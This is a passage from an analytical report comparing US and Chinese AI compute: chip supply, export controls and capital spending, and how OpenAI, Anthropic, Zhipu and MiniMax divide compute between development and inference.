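Most Chinese laboratories are probably below that level. According to Blablová and Rahman, dozens of developers share the country's AI chips, and much of the compute serves users. ChinaTalk also points out that to match an American laboratory, a Chinese one would need an unusually large share of the country's compute, which is difficult to get when so many companies are competing for it. ByteDance, which rents a lot of compute overseas, is the most likely exception. If it had 15 percent of China's compute, or 420,000 H100-equivalents, OpenAI would have only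 about four times as much. Alibaba may have a lot of compute too, but the Qwen team may not be able to use most of it. For Lin's own team, a gap of one to two orders of magnitude is quite believable.

### New chips

The world's AI computing power is growing so fast that new chips soon provide more of it than all earlier chips combined. Epoch AI estimates that the total tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of the compute in existence at the end of the year was less than a year old.

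China is further behind in the supply of new chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, or about 26 times Huawei's total. Even if the uncertainties all favoured Huawei, Nvidia's output would still be about 17 times as large in computing power.

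One company's output doesn't measure a country's compute. Nvidia sells to the whole world, and China also gets chips from smaller domestic designers, through smuggling and by renting them. American companies also buy many chips that Nvidia doesn't make. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's own processors, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, more than double what Huawei will make all year. The Institute for Progress, in an estimate cited by the Hudson Institute, puts total American production at about 43 to 111 times Huawei's 2026 output, so Lin's range describes new production well.

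Huawei's most urgent problem is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in advanced AI chips. China's manufacturers have only begun to make it in quantity. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the US restricted their sale in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects this supply to run out in 2026. Chinese-made stacks would be enough for only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Half of all the Ascend chips made that year will use slower memory that suits the first stage of inference, when the model reads the user's request, so counting them in H100-equivalents overstates their value for training. If Huawei can use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could remain around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

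Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, are more optimistic about China's capacity. They argue that China already has enough older lithography machines to print millions of advanced logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) in 2026. This conflicts with Epoch's estimate less than it appears to, because each of Huawei's recent chips contains two such dies, so 1.5 million chips require 3 million dies, and a laboratory can't use a die without memory. Still, some earlier forecasts were too low. According to McGuire, the US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, whereas Epoch now thinks Huawei alone made 800,000.

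If new chips continue to be divided this unevenly, the national gap will grow. If the world's stock triples again, with 72 percent of the new chips going to the United States and 5 percent to China, the US-to-China ratio by location would rise from about 7 to 1 to about 11 to 1. Lin's remark would then be true of the two countries as a whole.

#### The Horinger data centre

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows what China can build with its own chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images to track its growth. The first building was running in June 2025 with about 19,000 H100-equivalents. By August 2026, three buildings were running with a total of 81,000, and Epoch expects the site to have 141,000 by early 2028.

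The pace is impressive, but Horinger has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Even a laboratory using all of Horinger would have less than a twentieth of the capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Horinger provides about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, roughly half of what OpenAI's figures imply. China can make up for inefficient chips by using more electricity, but only if it has enough chips.

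### Capital spending

McGuire found in December 2025 that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. Goldman Sachs predicted a year ago that the ratio would reach nine by 2027, because it expected large increases in the United States and little growth at Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance.

The ratio in money happens to match the ratio in chips by location, but a dollar doesn't buy the same amount of compute in both countries. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, and at those prices the B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. A company that could buy only Huawei chips would therefore need to spend more than three times as much as an American rival to get the same amount of arithmetic. The two chips provide about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, so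 the disadvantage is smaller for some kinds of inference.

The spending figures are poor evidence about how willing Chinese companies are to invest, although their low spending could be a sign of caution, in line with what Yao said about risk. McGuire offers a simpler explanation, that Chinese companies spend less on data centres because they cannot get the chips to fill them. Capital spending also leaves out rented computing power, which is a running cost for the tenant. ByteDance, for example, could be using a large cluster in Malaysia that appears in the capital spending of the company that owns it.

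### Export rules and Chinese import limits in late 2026

At the end of November 2026, neither of the main routes to advanced American chips was fully open to Chinese companies. Nvidia had stopped shipping the best chip the US allows China to buy, after the Chinese government blocked most imports of it. A new US rule also restricted the supply of chips to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies.

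The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the limits several times since. On 13 January 2026, three days after Lin spoke, the Commerce Department eased the rules for Nvidia's H200 (Mayer Brown, *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem*, 2026). Exporters could apply for licences case by case, but the chips had to pass through the United States, where they incurred a 25 percent tariff. The H200 has the same kind of processor as the H100 but more memory bandwidth, and it has more than six times the processing power of the H20.

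For months the change made almost no difference. Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March, according to the Institute for Progress, but then reportedly paused production while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Levi Li, 2026) reported that more Chinese buyers had licences but deliveries were still negligible. Sales then picked up briefly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), and several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

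AsiaOne also reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Counted as one H100 each, they would increase ChinaTalk's figure for chips inside China by about a third. Part of the shortage that Chinese laboratories face is therefore their own government's choice. McGuire argued in 2025 that Beijing was almost certainly refusing the weaker H20 to win access to better chips. That looks less likely now that Beijing has turned away most of the better chips too. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep depending on Nvidia.

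The other route was rental, which US rules had generally allowed. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department filed a rule to restrict it, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Anyone who supplies advanced chips to an overseas data centre now needs a licence if the centre provides significant amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

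Rental may be the largest source of Chinese compute, so this rule could matter more than the halt in H200 sales. Technopolis News reports that the investment bank Jefferies forecast the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion of revenue in the following year. At $40,000 a chip, the lower figure would pay for about 1.1 million chips, each equivalent to several H100s. That would suggest overseas rental was about to become much larger than ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025. This is only a rough indication, because Nvidia's revenue includes networking equipment and some of the lost customers would not be Chinese.

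How much compute the rule will take away depends on enforcement and on how officials interpret "significant". Congress may tighten the limits further. According to Didi Tang of the Associated Press, in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the House has passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, and senators have proposed tracking AI chips after sale and giving Congress a say over licences to sell them to China.

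## How US companies divide their compute

OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025, the years for which outsiders have a breakdown, both spent more on development compute than on inference. This supports part of premise 2, that American laboratories give much of their compute to exploratory research. But development includes a lot of routine work, and neither company publishes how much of it is exploratory. The breakdowns are also out of date, because by late 2026 each company was spending on compute at roughly six or seven times the earlier rate.

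Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs share chips with the rest of their parent companies, which makes them harder to study, so OpenAI and Anthropic have to serve as examples for the other American labs.

### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on development compute and $1.8 billion on inference, making development 74 percent of the total. OpenAI owned very few chips then, so its payments to cloud companies cover nearly all the compute it used.

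The numbers come from documents that investors received in September 2024 and journalists later saw. The documents put training compute at $3 billion and inference at $1.8 billion, partly by projecting the last quarter of the year. They also listed $1 billion of research compute "amortized" over several years, meaning the accounts spread the cost over those years. Epoch assumed a two-year period, so the $1 billion charge represented $2 billion of actual spending. This assumption makes little difference to the split. A three-year period would raise development's share to 77 percent, and leaving out the adjustment would lower it to 69 percent.

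Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models matters more, because the $1.8 billion probably leaves it out. Microsoft licensed the models for its own products, such as Copilot, and paid for that inference itself. Epoch thinks this inference may have cost less than OpenAI's own. If it cost the same, development would fall to 58 percent of all spending on compute for OpenAI's models.

Epoch also estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced in the year to March 2025. GPT-4.5 was probably the most expensive. Epoch estimated that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying the middle values gives roughly $400 million. For the other models, Epoch estimated the number of arithmetic operations in training and converted it into a rental cost. It assumed that the extra training for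 o1 and the other early reasoning models took 1 to 30 percent as much compute as training the underlying models.

All the final runs together cost about $500 million, which Denain and Wu put more exactly at 9.6 percent of development spending. The estimate is rough, but even with every number for GPT-4.5 at the top of its range, that run would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of what OpenAI spent on development.

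OpenAI's categories don't show what the other $4.5 billion was spent on. The company recorded $3 billion as training, about six times what Epoch thinks the final runs cost, so "training" must have included experiments, data generation or models that were never released. The $2 billion for "research", 29 percent of all compute, may not all have been exploratory, since it could equally include small test runs for the next version of an existing model.

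### Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic devoted a smaller share of its compute to development. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $4.1 billion on development and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, so development took 60 percent. The total of $6.8 billion is the same as OpenAI's a year earlier.

| Company and year | Development | Inference | Development's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
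| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |

Both figures are somewhat speculative. The Information, a technology news outlet, had reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion training models, and Epoch interpreted this as spending on all development compute. The inference figure is derived from a gross margin of 40 percent, also reported by The Information, which means that Anthropic kept 40 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying the direct costs of its service. On revenue of $4.5 billion, those direct costs would be $2.7 billion. They may include costs other than chips, and they may not include the cost of serving people who use Claude, Anthropic's model, for free.

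Epoch's total looks right, although the figures that support it don't show whether the split is correct. Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, draws on the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before a planned sale of shares to the public, and on a November amendment. According to the profile, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025. For Epoch's total to be correct, the company must have spent another $2.4 billion in the last three months. That is consistent with the $2.0 billion it spent in the three months before and the more than $3 billion it spent in the three months after.

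### Spending in 2026

OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI describes as roughly triple its 2025 budget. That implies about $17 billion in 2025, which is consistent with OpenAI's reported accounts for that year. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors, OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and paid close to half of that to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. The match is approximate because OpenAI also pays Microsoft a share of its revenue and rents compute from other companies.

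Development probably took a smaller share of OpenAI's compute in 2025 than in 2024. Epoch AI cites a projection that development compute would cost about $9 billion in 2025. That would be a little over half of the $17 billion budget, down from about three quarters in 2024. The projection and the budget come from different dates, so the true share could easily be ten points higher or lower. Still, one would expect the share to fall as ChatGPT gained users.

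No breakdown of OpenAI's $50 billion has become public, and the company's losses don't reveal one. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026, although revenue had grown by about half since the second. Losses like this could come from heavy spending on research or from serving a very large number of free users. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August.

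Anthropic has nearly caught up with OpenAI in spending. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These costs have grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. As recently as February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast that the company was spending "somewhat less than some of the other players". Kim quotes the remark in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* and argues that Anthropic had underestimated how fast demand would grow. The company has since made up for this, and Sacra reports that $69.8 billion of its purchase and lease commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026.

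#### What Anthropic's filing shows about the split

Press reports of Anthropic's S-1 filing conflict on how the company divides its compute in 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that in the first half of the year the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and development. These figures would put research and development at 80 percent of a $12.1 billion total, but according to EconoTimes, the filing gives only $8.9 billion for all compute and infrastructure.

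The $9.7 billion therefore can't be compute alone. It may be Anthropic's entire research and development expense, including researchers' pay. Companies often break down the same costs both by purpose and by what the money bought, and a reader can easily mistake a figure from one breakdown for part of the other.

If that is what happened, and if the $2.4 billion went mostly to compute, up to $6.5 billion, or 73 percent of the total, was left for development. The real share could be much lower, because Anthropic also uses compute to serve free users and to run Claude for its own sales and office staff, and some or all of that may come out of the same $6.5 billion.

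Comparing these figures with 2025 makes a high development share somewhat easier to believe. That year, Anthropic spent 60 cents on inference for every dollar of revenue, according to Epoch. At the same rate, inference would have cost $9.8 billion in the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.3 billion. That is more than the whole compute bill, so inference spending must have fallen as a share of revenue, which left room for development spending to grow even while sales rose fourteenfold in a year. Anthropic probably still spent more on development than on serving customers in early 2026, but the reported figures don't prove it.

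Sacra reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72 in the third quarter, mainly because the company bought $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices. Sacra does not report whether Anthropic used the extra compute to run Claude for customers or to train Claude's successor.

### Shortages and rationing

American laboratories have also struggled to meet customer demand. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, despite record investment. Amodei told developers at a conference that Anthropic's rapid growth had greatly increased its need for computing power, according to a New York Times article quoted in Parekh's *Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth*. Between May and October the company agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX, according to Forlini's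 *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Anthropic also competes for chips with its suppliers, and it warns investors in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might put their own needs first.

When compute is short, a company has to choose between serving users and doing research. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits on how much its paying subscribers could use Claude Code, its programming tool. That same year, if Epoch's figures are right, it put 60 percent of its compute spending into development. Anthropic could have moved some of its development chips to customers but limited their use instead. This is better evidence for Lin's claim than the percentages alone, because it shows a company protecting development when customers were asking for more. It doesn't show what kind of development Anthropic was protecting, and some of the chips may have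 been unsuitable for serving customers or tied up in a training run.

Researchers at OpenAI seem to have borne part of the compute shortage. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that they had to apply to senior executives for computing credits, and that those working on something other than large language models often got none, or too few to find out whether their idea worked. If the report is accurate, OpenAI's overall spending on development is a poor guide to how much compute an unusual project gets there, and a researcher with an unproven idea could run short even though the company has more than a million chips.

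OpenAI also announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, its video generator, while it concentrated on coding tools and business customers. Video had been expensive to develop as well as to run. Based on Epoch's estimates for 2024, an early version, Sora Turbo, could have taken more compute to train than GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT that year.

Sora's closure could support Lin's claim or weaken it. Sora was a consumer product, so closing it freed chips that researchers might use. But OpenAI had also presented video generation as a way to teach models how the physical world behaves, which is one of the less proven routes to more capable AI, so the closure may have cut risky research too. The chips could also have gone to another product, such as one that writes code for businesses. Without knowing where they went, one can conclude only that OpenAI had to drop things it would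 have liked to keep, as Lin said Chinese teams must.

### How much of the development is exploratory

Exploratory research took at most $4.5 billion of OpenAI's compute in 2024, or 66 percent of the total. That is what remains of development compute after subtracting the final training runs. Mark Chen said in 2025 that OpenAI puts more compute into exploration than into training the finished model. If this was already true in 2024, exploration took at least $500 million, or 7 percent.

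A range from 7 to 66 percent is too wide to confirm that American laboratories give "much" of their compute to exploratory research. But even at the low end, OpenAI would have spent more on exploration than two Chinese rivals, Zhipu and MiniMax, together spent on all their development compute in the twelve-month periods that Denain and Wu examined.

#### The dispute at OpenAI

Ten current and former employees told the Financial Times, for its article on computing credits, that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT, and that several senior people had left as a result. The best known was Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who had helped to lead the work on reasoning models. Tworek left in January 2026 and wrote of wanting to try kinds of research that were hard to do at OpenAI. The newspaper reported that the company's leaders had refused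 Tworek's request for more compute and staff. Tworek was interested in continual learning, one of Yao's examples of an unproven problem.

Chen rejected the newspaper's account and said that long-term, foundational research still took up the majority of OpenAI's compute and investment. Chen helps decide where the chips go, but the statement is hard to reconcile with the estimates for 2025 unless "foundational research" has a very broad meaning. If development took a little over half of OpenAI's compute and final runs took a tenth of that share, less than half of the total was left for all other development work, including data generation and routine tests. Chen may have meant a majority of the research division's compute, or may have counted improvements to known methods as long-term research. Either usage would be reasonable, but the statement would then not show that most of the company's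 compute went to unproven ideas.

The former employees' evidence also has limits. People who leave because a company turned down their projects are likely to think it takes too few risks, and a laboratory has to refuse most proposals even when its exploration budget is large. The language models that OpenAI favoured were also a research subject, because reinforcement learning for reasoning was still producing new results. Lin made a similar point at the summit, saying that nobody had yet given this method all the compute it could use.

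The dispute does show that American laboratories face the same kind of pressure that Lin described in China. Yao thought commercial pressure had weakened OpenAI's ability to invent, and the Financial Times's sources agreed. Lin had used OpenAI as his main example of American investment in next-generation research.

#### Sutskever's argument

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, argued that the large laboratories have less research compute than their budgets suggest. Sutskever now runs Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up that had raised $3 billion and had no product at the time. He said that much of the large companies' money is earmarked for inference, and that a company with a product also has to put many of its researchers to work on features for it. He argued that the gap in research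 compute between a large laboratory and his own start-up is therefore much smaller than it looks.

Patel objected that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than Safe Superintelligence had raised in total. Sutskever replied that what matters is how a company uses its compute. A large lab, he said, divides it among many projects and several kinds of model, including image and video models, so each project gets only part of it.

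The figures for 2024 partly support this argument. Inference took only about a quarter of OpenAI's compute, which left $4.5 billion for everything else. The argument then depends on how much of that went to product features and competing projects. A start-up that spent $1 billion a year on compute could devote all of it to one unproven idea. It is quite possible that other work absorbed 78 percent of OpenAI's $4.5 billion, in which case OpenAI had no more than $1 billion for unproven ideas.

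The growth of compute budgets by 2026 weakens Sutskever's conclusion that a start-up can keep up, though he may well be right about the share of compute that reaches risky research. If OpenAI spent half of its $50 billion budget on development and a tenth of that half on final training runs, $22.5 billion would remain. Other work would have to absorb about 96 percent of that remainder to bring OpenAI down to the start-up's level.

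Sutskever's remark that loans are meant for inference also needs some qualification. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion for chips that Anthropic will use. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the loan from the lease payments. As Epoch describes it, the arrangement doesn't reserve the chips for serving customers, but the monthly payments give Anthropic a reason to keep enough of them earning money.

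Sutskever had an obvious interest in making the argument, since his company has far less compute than its rivals and needs investors to believe that this doesn't matter. The argument also does little to make Chinese laboratories look better off, because companies such as Alibaba must also subtract the compute they use to serve their own customers.

#### Large experiments with unreleased models

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents, copies of a model that each work through a long task on their own, had found it in 88 hours. That equals about a hundred years of continuous work by one agent. Nobody had asked for the result as a product, and the attempt was not certain to succeed.

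The example supports Lin's description of American laboratories, but the amount of compute was probably small for OpenAI. Live Science's figures don't show how many chips each agent used. If each had kept one H100 fully occupied, the project would have needed 10,000 H100s for less than four days. That is 0.6 percent of the roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. With ten chips per agent, it would have needed 6 percent. A laboratory with 100,000 chips would have needed a tenth of them in the first case and all of them in the second. A company with a very large stock of chips can therefore attempt projects that would stop all other work at a smaller one, without giving research an unusual share of its compute.

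The project also used AI to do research rather than looking for a new way to build AI. The people who ran it took a mathematical risk, but they used an existing model. The project would count towards the next paradigm only if what they learned about coordinating thousands of agents turned out to be a general method.

Laboratories are also using their own models more for AI research. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. Those prices exceed OpenAI's compute costs, and growth that fast can't last long. But a growing part of development now consists of running finished or nearly finished models, so dividing chips into "training" and "inference" is even less useful for judging Lin's claim.

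Anthropic appears to have staked its business on this kind of work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core plan as "closing the loop", meaning having AI systems improve the next AI systems. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic warns in the filing that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Using an agent to write experiment code is proven and carries little research risk, but nobody has shown that a system can keep improving itself with little human help. Lin and Yao both named something close to such self-improvement as a candidate for the next paradigm. If Mowshowitz is right, at least some of Anthropic's development compute is going to the kind of risky research Lin meant.

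#### Start-ups without products

The clearest cases of exploratory research in the United States are at companies much smaller than OpenAI. A start-up with no product to deliver can use nearly all its compute on ideas that may fail. Safe Superintelligence is the best-funded example. TechCrunch reported that Flapping Airplanes, a new laboratory that wants to train models on far less data, raised $180 million in January 2026. The Information reported the same month that Tworek was seeking between $500 million and $1 billion for his own start-up, Core Automation, to work on models that keep learning after training.

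When a large laboratory such as OpenAI turns down a risky project, the researcher can sometimes leave and find investors to fund it elsewhere, so the work stays in the country. National totals would miss this work if they counted only the leading laboratories. The sums are still modest next to the large companies' budgets. Even if Tworek got the full $1 billion, the three start-ups would have raised $4.2 billion between them, to cover salaries and several years of work. Anthropic spent more than twice that on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

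## How Chinese companies divide their compute

The two Chinese laboratories with public accounts, Zhipu and MiniMax, spent far more on development than on inference in 2025, so premise 3, that Chinese laboratories use most of their compute for delivery, is false for them. But both are small, and together they probably used no more than about 2 percent of China's compute. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have far more chips and users. Lin's description may well fit them, although no public breakdown exists to confirm it.

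### Zhipu and MiniMax in 2025

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, listed its shares in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. MiniMax, which makes language and video models and a companion app called Talkie, followed the next day. Both companies' accounts were therefore already public when Lin spoke on 10 January. Epoch AI took the Chinese figures in this table from the two companies' prospectuses, the documents that companies publish before selling shares.

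| Company and period | Development | Inference | Development's share | Development at an annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | $366 million |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | $189 million |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | $4.1 billion |

Anthropic devoted a smaller share of its compute spending to development than Zhipu or MiniMax did, but still spent about 11 times as much on it as Zhipu and 22 times as much as MiniMax. Its lead in total compute spending was larger, at about 18 times Zhipu's and 28 times MiniMax's. How the Chinese companies divided their compute therefore narrowed the gap in development spending, while Lin's remark would lead a listener to expect a wider one.

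The high shares probably reflect the companies' age more than their nationality. Zhipu had revenue of only $27 million in the half-year and MiniMax $53 million in the nine months, so neither had many paying customers to serve. A young company still building its main product will spend most of its compute on development whether or not it favors risky research.

Neither company can represent the whole country. Together they spent about $620 million a year on compute. At a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour, that would pay for 24,000 to 47,000 H100-class chips running all year, or 1 to 2 percent of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted for China.

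### Final training runs

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 12.3 percent of development compute at Zhipu and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, compared with about 10 percent at OpenAI in 2024. As with OpenAI's models, they converted the arithmetic operations in each run into the cost of renting chips. Chips in a training run usually reach 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed, and less in reinforcement learning. For example, a run of 10²⁴ operations at a quarter of peak speed takes about 1.1 million chip-hours on an H800, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. At $2 an hour, that costs about $2.2 million.

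MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final training run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2 percent, with a range of 6 to 24 percent.

The 22.6 percent may also be too high because the estimate of MiniMax's development compute may be too low. Denain and Wu put that compute at $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, but Epoch's other figure is $142 million for just the last nine of those months. The two figures are unlikely both to be right, because MiniMax's prospectus implies that the company spent about $50 million on research and development in the first three months, and most of its research and development spending goes on compute. If the nine-month figure is correct, final runs took closer to 18 percent.

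Exploratory research could have taken at most 84 percent of all compute at Zhipu and 61 percent at MiniMax, because final training runs used the rest. The equivalent limit for OpenAI in 2024 was 66 percent. These limits are too loose to show that any of the three took more risks than the others.

If companies behind the frontier can skip many experiments, final runs should take up a larger share of their development compute. MiniMax fits this prediction but Zhipu does not, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle it. They also cite Anthropic's accusation that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. If the accusation is accurate, Anthropic's chips generated some of the data for MiniMax's models, and MiniMax's own compute spending does not include that work.

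### What the 2025 figures may miss

In the first half of 2025, 85 percent of Zhipu's revenue came from models it installed on customers' own machines. Those customers supplied the chips, so most of the inference on Zhipu's models is missing from Zhipu's accounts. By a rough estimate, serving these customers online at the same cost per yuan of revenue as its existing online customers would have added about $23 million of inference and lowered development's share from 95 to 85 percent.

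This correction makes sense when counting how all of China's chips are used, because the customers' machines belong under delivery. The original 95 percent is the better measure of how much delivery limited research inside Zhipu, since its researchers could not have used a state bank's servers for experiments.

The inference figures may also leave out some of the compute used to serve free users. MiniMax had 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, but only about 1.8 million people paid for its consumer products in that period. Some companies record the cost of serving free users as marketing. If MiniMax does, the $39 million it reported for selling and distribution includes some inference. Even if that whole sum had been spent on compute for free users, development would still have taken 65 percent of MiniMax's compute, slightly more than at Anthropic. Under the same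 extreme assumption, and after the correction for customers' machines, development's share at Zhipu would be 75 percent.

According to Denain and Wu, Zhipu's development figure covers only fees to outside suppliers of compute and leaves out servers that the company owns or leases, so it may be too low. On the other hand, the research and development total may include training that Zhipu did for a particular customer, which Lin would probably call delivery. None of these corrections is likely to bring development below half of either company's compute in 2025.

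### The accounts for 2026

By the first half of 2026, delivery was taking a much larger share of compute at Zhipu and a somewhat larger share at MiniMax. The newer accounts do not separate compute from researchers' pay and other costs, but dividing research and development expenses by the sum of those expenses and the cost of sales gives a usable estimate of research's share of compute. For the periods covered by the prospectuses, these estimates are within three percentage points of the actual shares.

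| Period | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 94% | 82% |
| All of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
| First half of 2026 | 75% | 76% |

The 2026 figures come from the *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) that Zhipu and MiniMax each published. MiniMax's full-year 2025 share follows from the revenue margin and research spending in CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026).

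Zhipu changed more because it shifted from installations on customers' machines to online access, for which it has to supply the chips. Installations fell from 85 to 13.5 percent of revenue, and online access made up the rest. Zhipu's cost of sales rose more than sevenfold in a year, mainly because of computing fees, while research and development spending rose by a third. The newer figure is also more reliable, because much less of the inference now runs unseen on customers' machines.

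The true compute shares for 2026 are probably a little lower than the table shows, because research and development expenses include a lot of pay. Subtracting each company's entire wage bill from those expenses, which overcorrects, lowers both shares to about 70 percent.

As a separate check, Zhipu tells investors that its online revenue per yuan of compute, counting both training and inference, rose about 14 times in a year. Since online revenue rose 28 times, compute spending must have roughly doubled, to about 2.6 to 2.8 billion yuan for the half-year. Even if the whole cost of sales of 0.7 billion yuan was inference, about three quarters of the compute spending was left for development. So much compute spending would leave little of Zhipu's other expenses for researchers' pay, so the company may be counting some hardware or advance payments as compute. Still, both methods point to a development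 share of 70 to 75 percent.

That is close to OpenAI's 74 percent in 2024 and to the 73 percent that Anthropic may have reached in early 2026. The difference in dollars is still very large, however. Excluding staff pay, Zhipu and MiniMax together spent about $470 million on development in the first half of 2026, while Anthropic spent up to $6.5 billion. The ratio was about 7 to 1 in 2025 and could now be as high as 14 to 1.

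Zhipu also states in its announcement that inference now costs the industry more than training, which seems to contradict its own accounts. The two are compatible if "training" means only the final run. If final runs still took about 12 percent of Zhipu's development compute, they cost 200 to 260 million yuan in the half-year, far less than the 700 million it spent supplying its services. A researcher who compares services only with the final run could honestly conclude that services take most of the compute, even at a company where all development together takes far more.

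#### What Zhipu's development money bought

Much of Zhipu's recent development looks like what Tang called "scaling the known". GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, has the same design and number of parameters as GLM-5.2. The team spent a month giving it more reinforcement learning on long tasks, and in the company's own test it completed over 50 percent more coding tasks than GLM-5.2. Zhipu also says that its research problems should come from real tasks and that the results should go straight into the next model. That rule is sensible for a company with customers, but it would exclude much of the research Yao wanted more of.

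Zhipu also does some exploratory research. It reports early experiments with a design that passes data through the same layers several times, so the model can do more computation without more parameters. It also wants each model to build the training environments for the next one, although it says engineers still do much of this work. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) reports advertisements for a new Zhipu unit called X-Lab, which explores new architectures and has openings in robotics. Neither source shows how much compute these projects get.

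### Alibaba

Alibaba, where Lin worked, has much more delivery work than Zhipu or MiniMax. It spent $17 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to the Fortune report *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze* (Gordon, 2026). That is about 45 times Zhipu's yearly compute bill, although the $17 billion also covers buildings and ordinary servers. Alibaba Cloud's model service reportedly had 300,000 business customers as early as 2024.

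The share of compute that goes to delivery depends on whether Lin's "our compute" meant Alibaba's or the Qwen team's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alibaba has 100 units of compute. It rents 60 to cloud customers, uses 25 for its own shops and apps, and gives 15 to the Qwen team, which uses 5 of them for requests from customers and product teams. Delivery then takes 90 percent of Alibaba's compute but a third of the Qwen team's. The difference matters a great deal for any comparison with Anthropic, which has no comparable cloud business.

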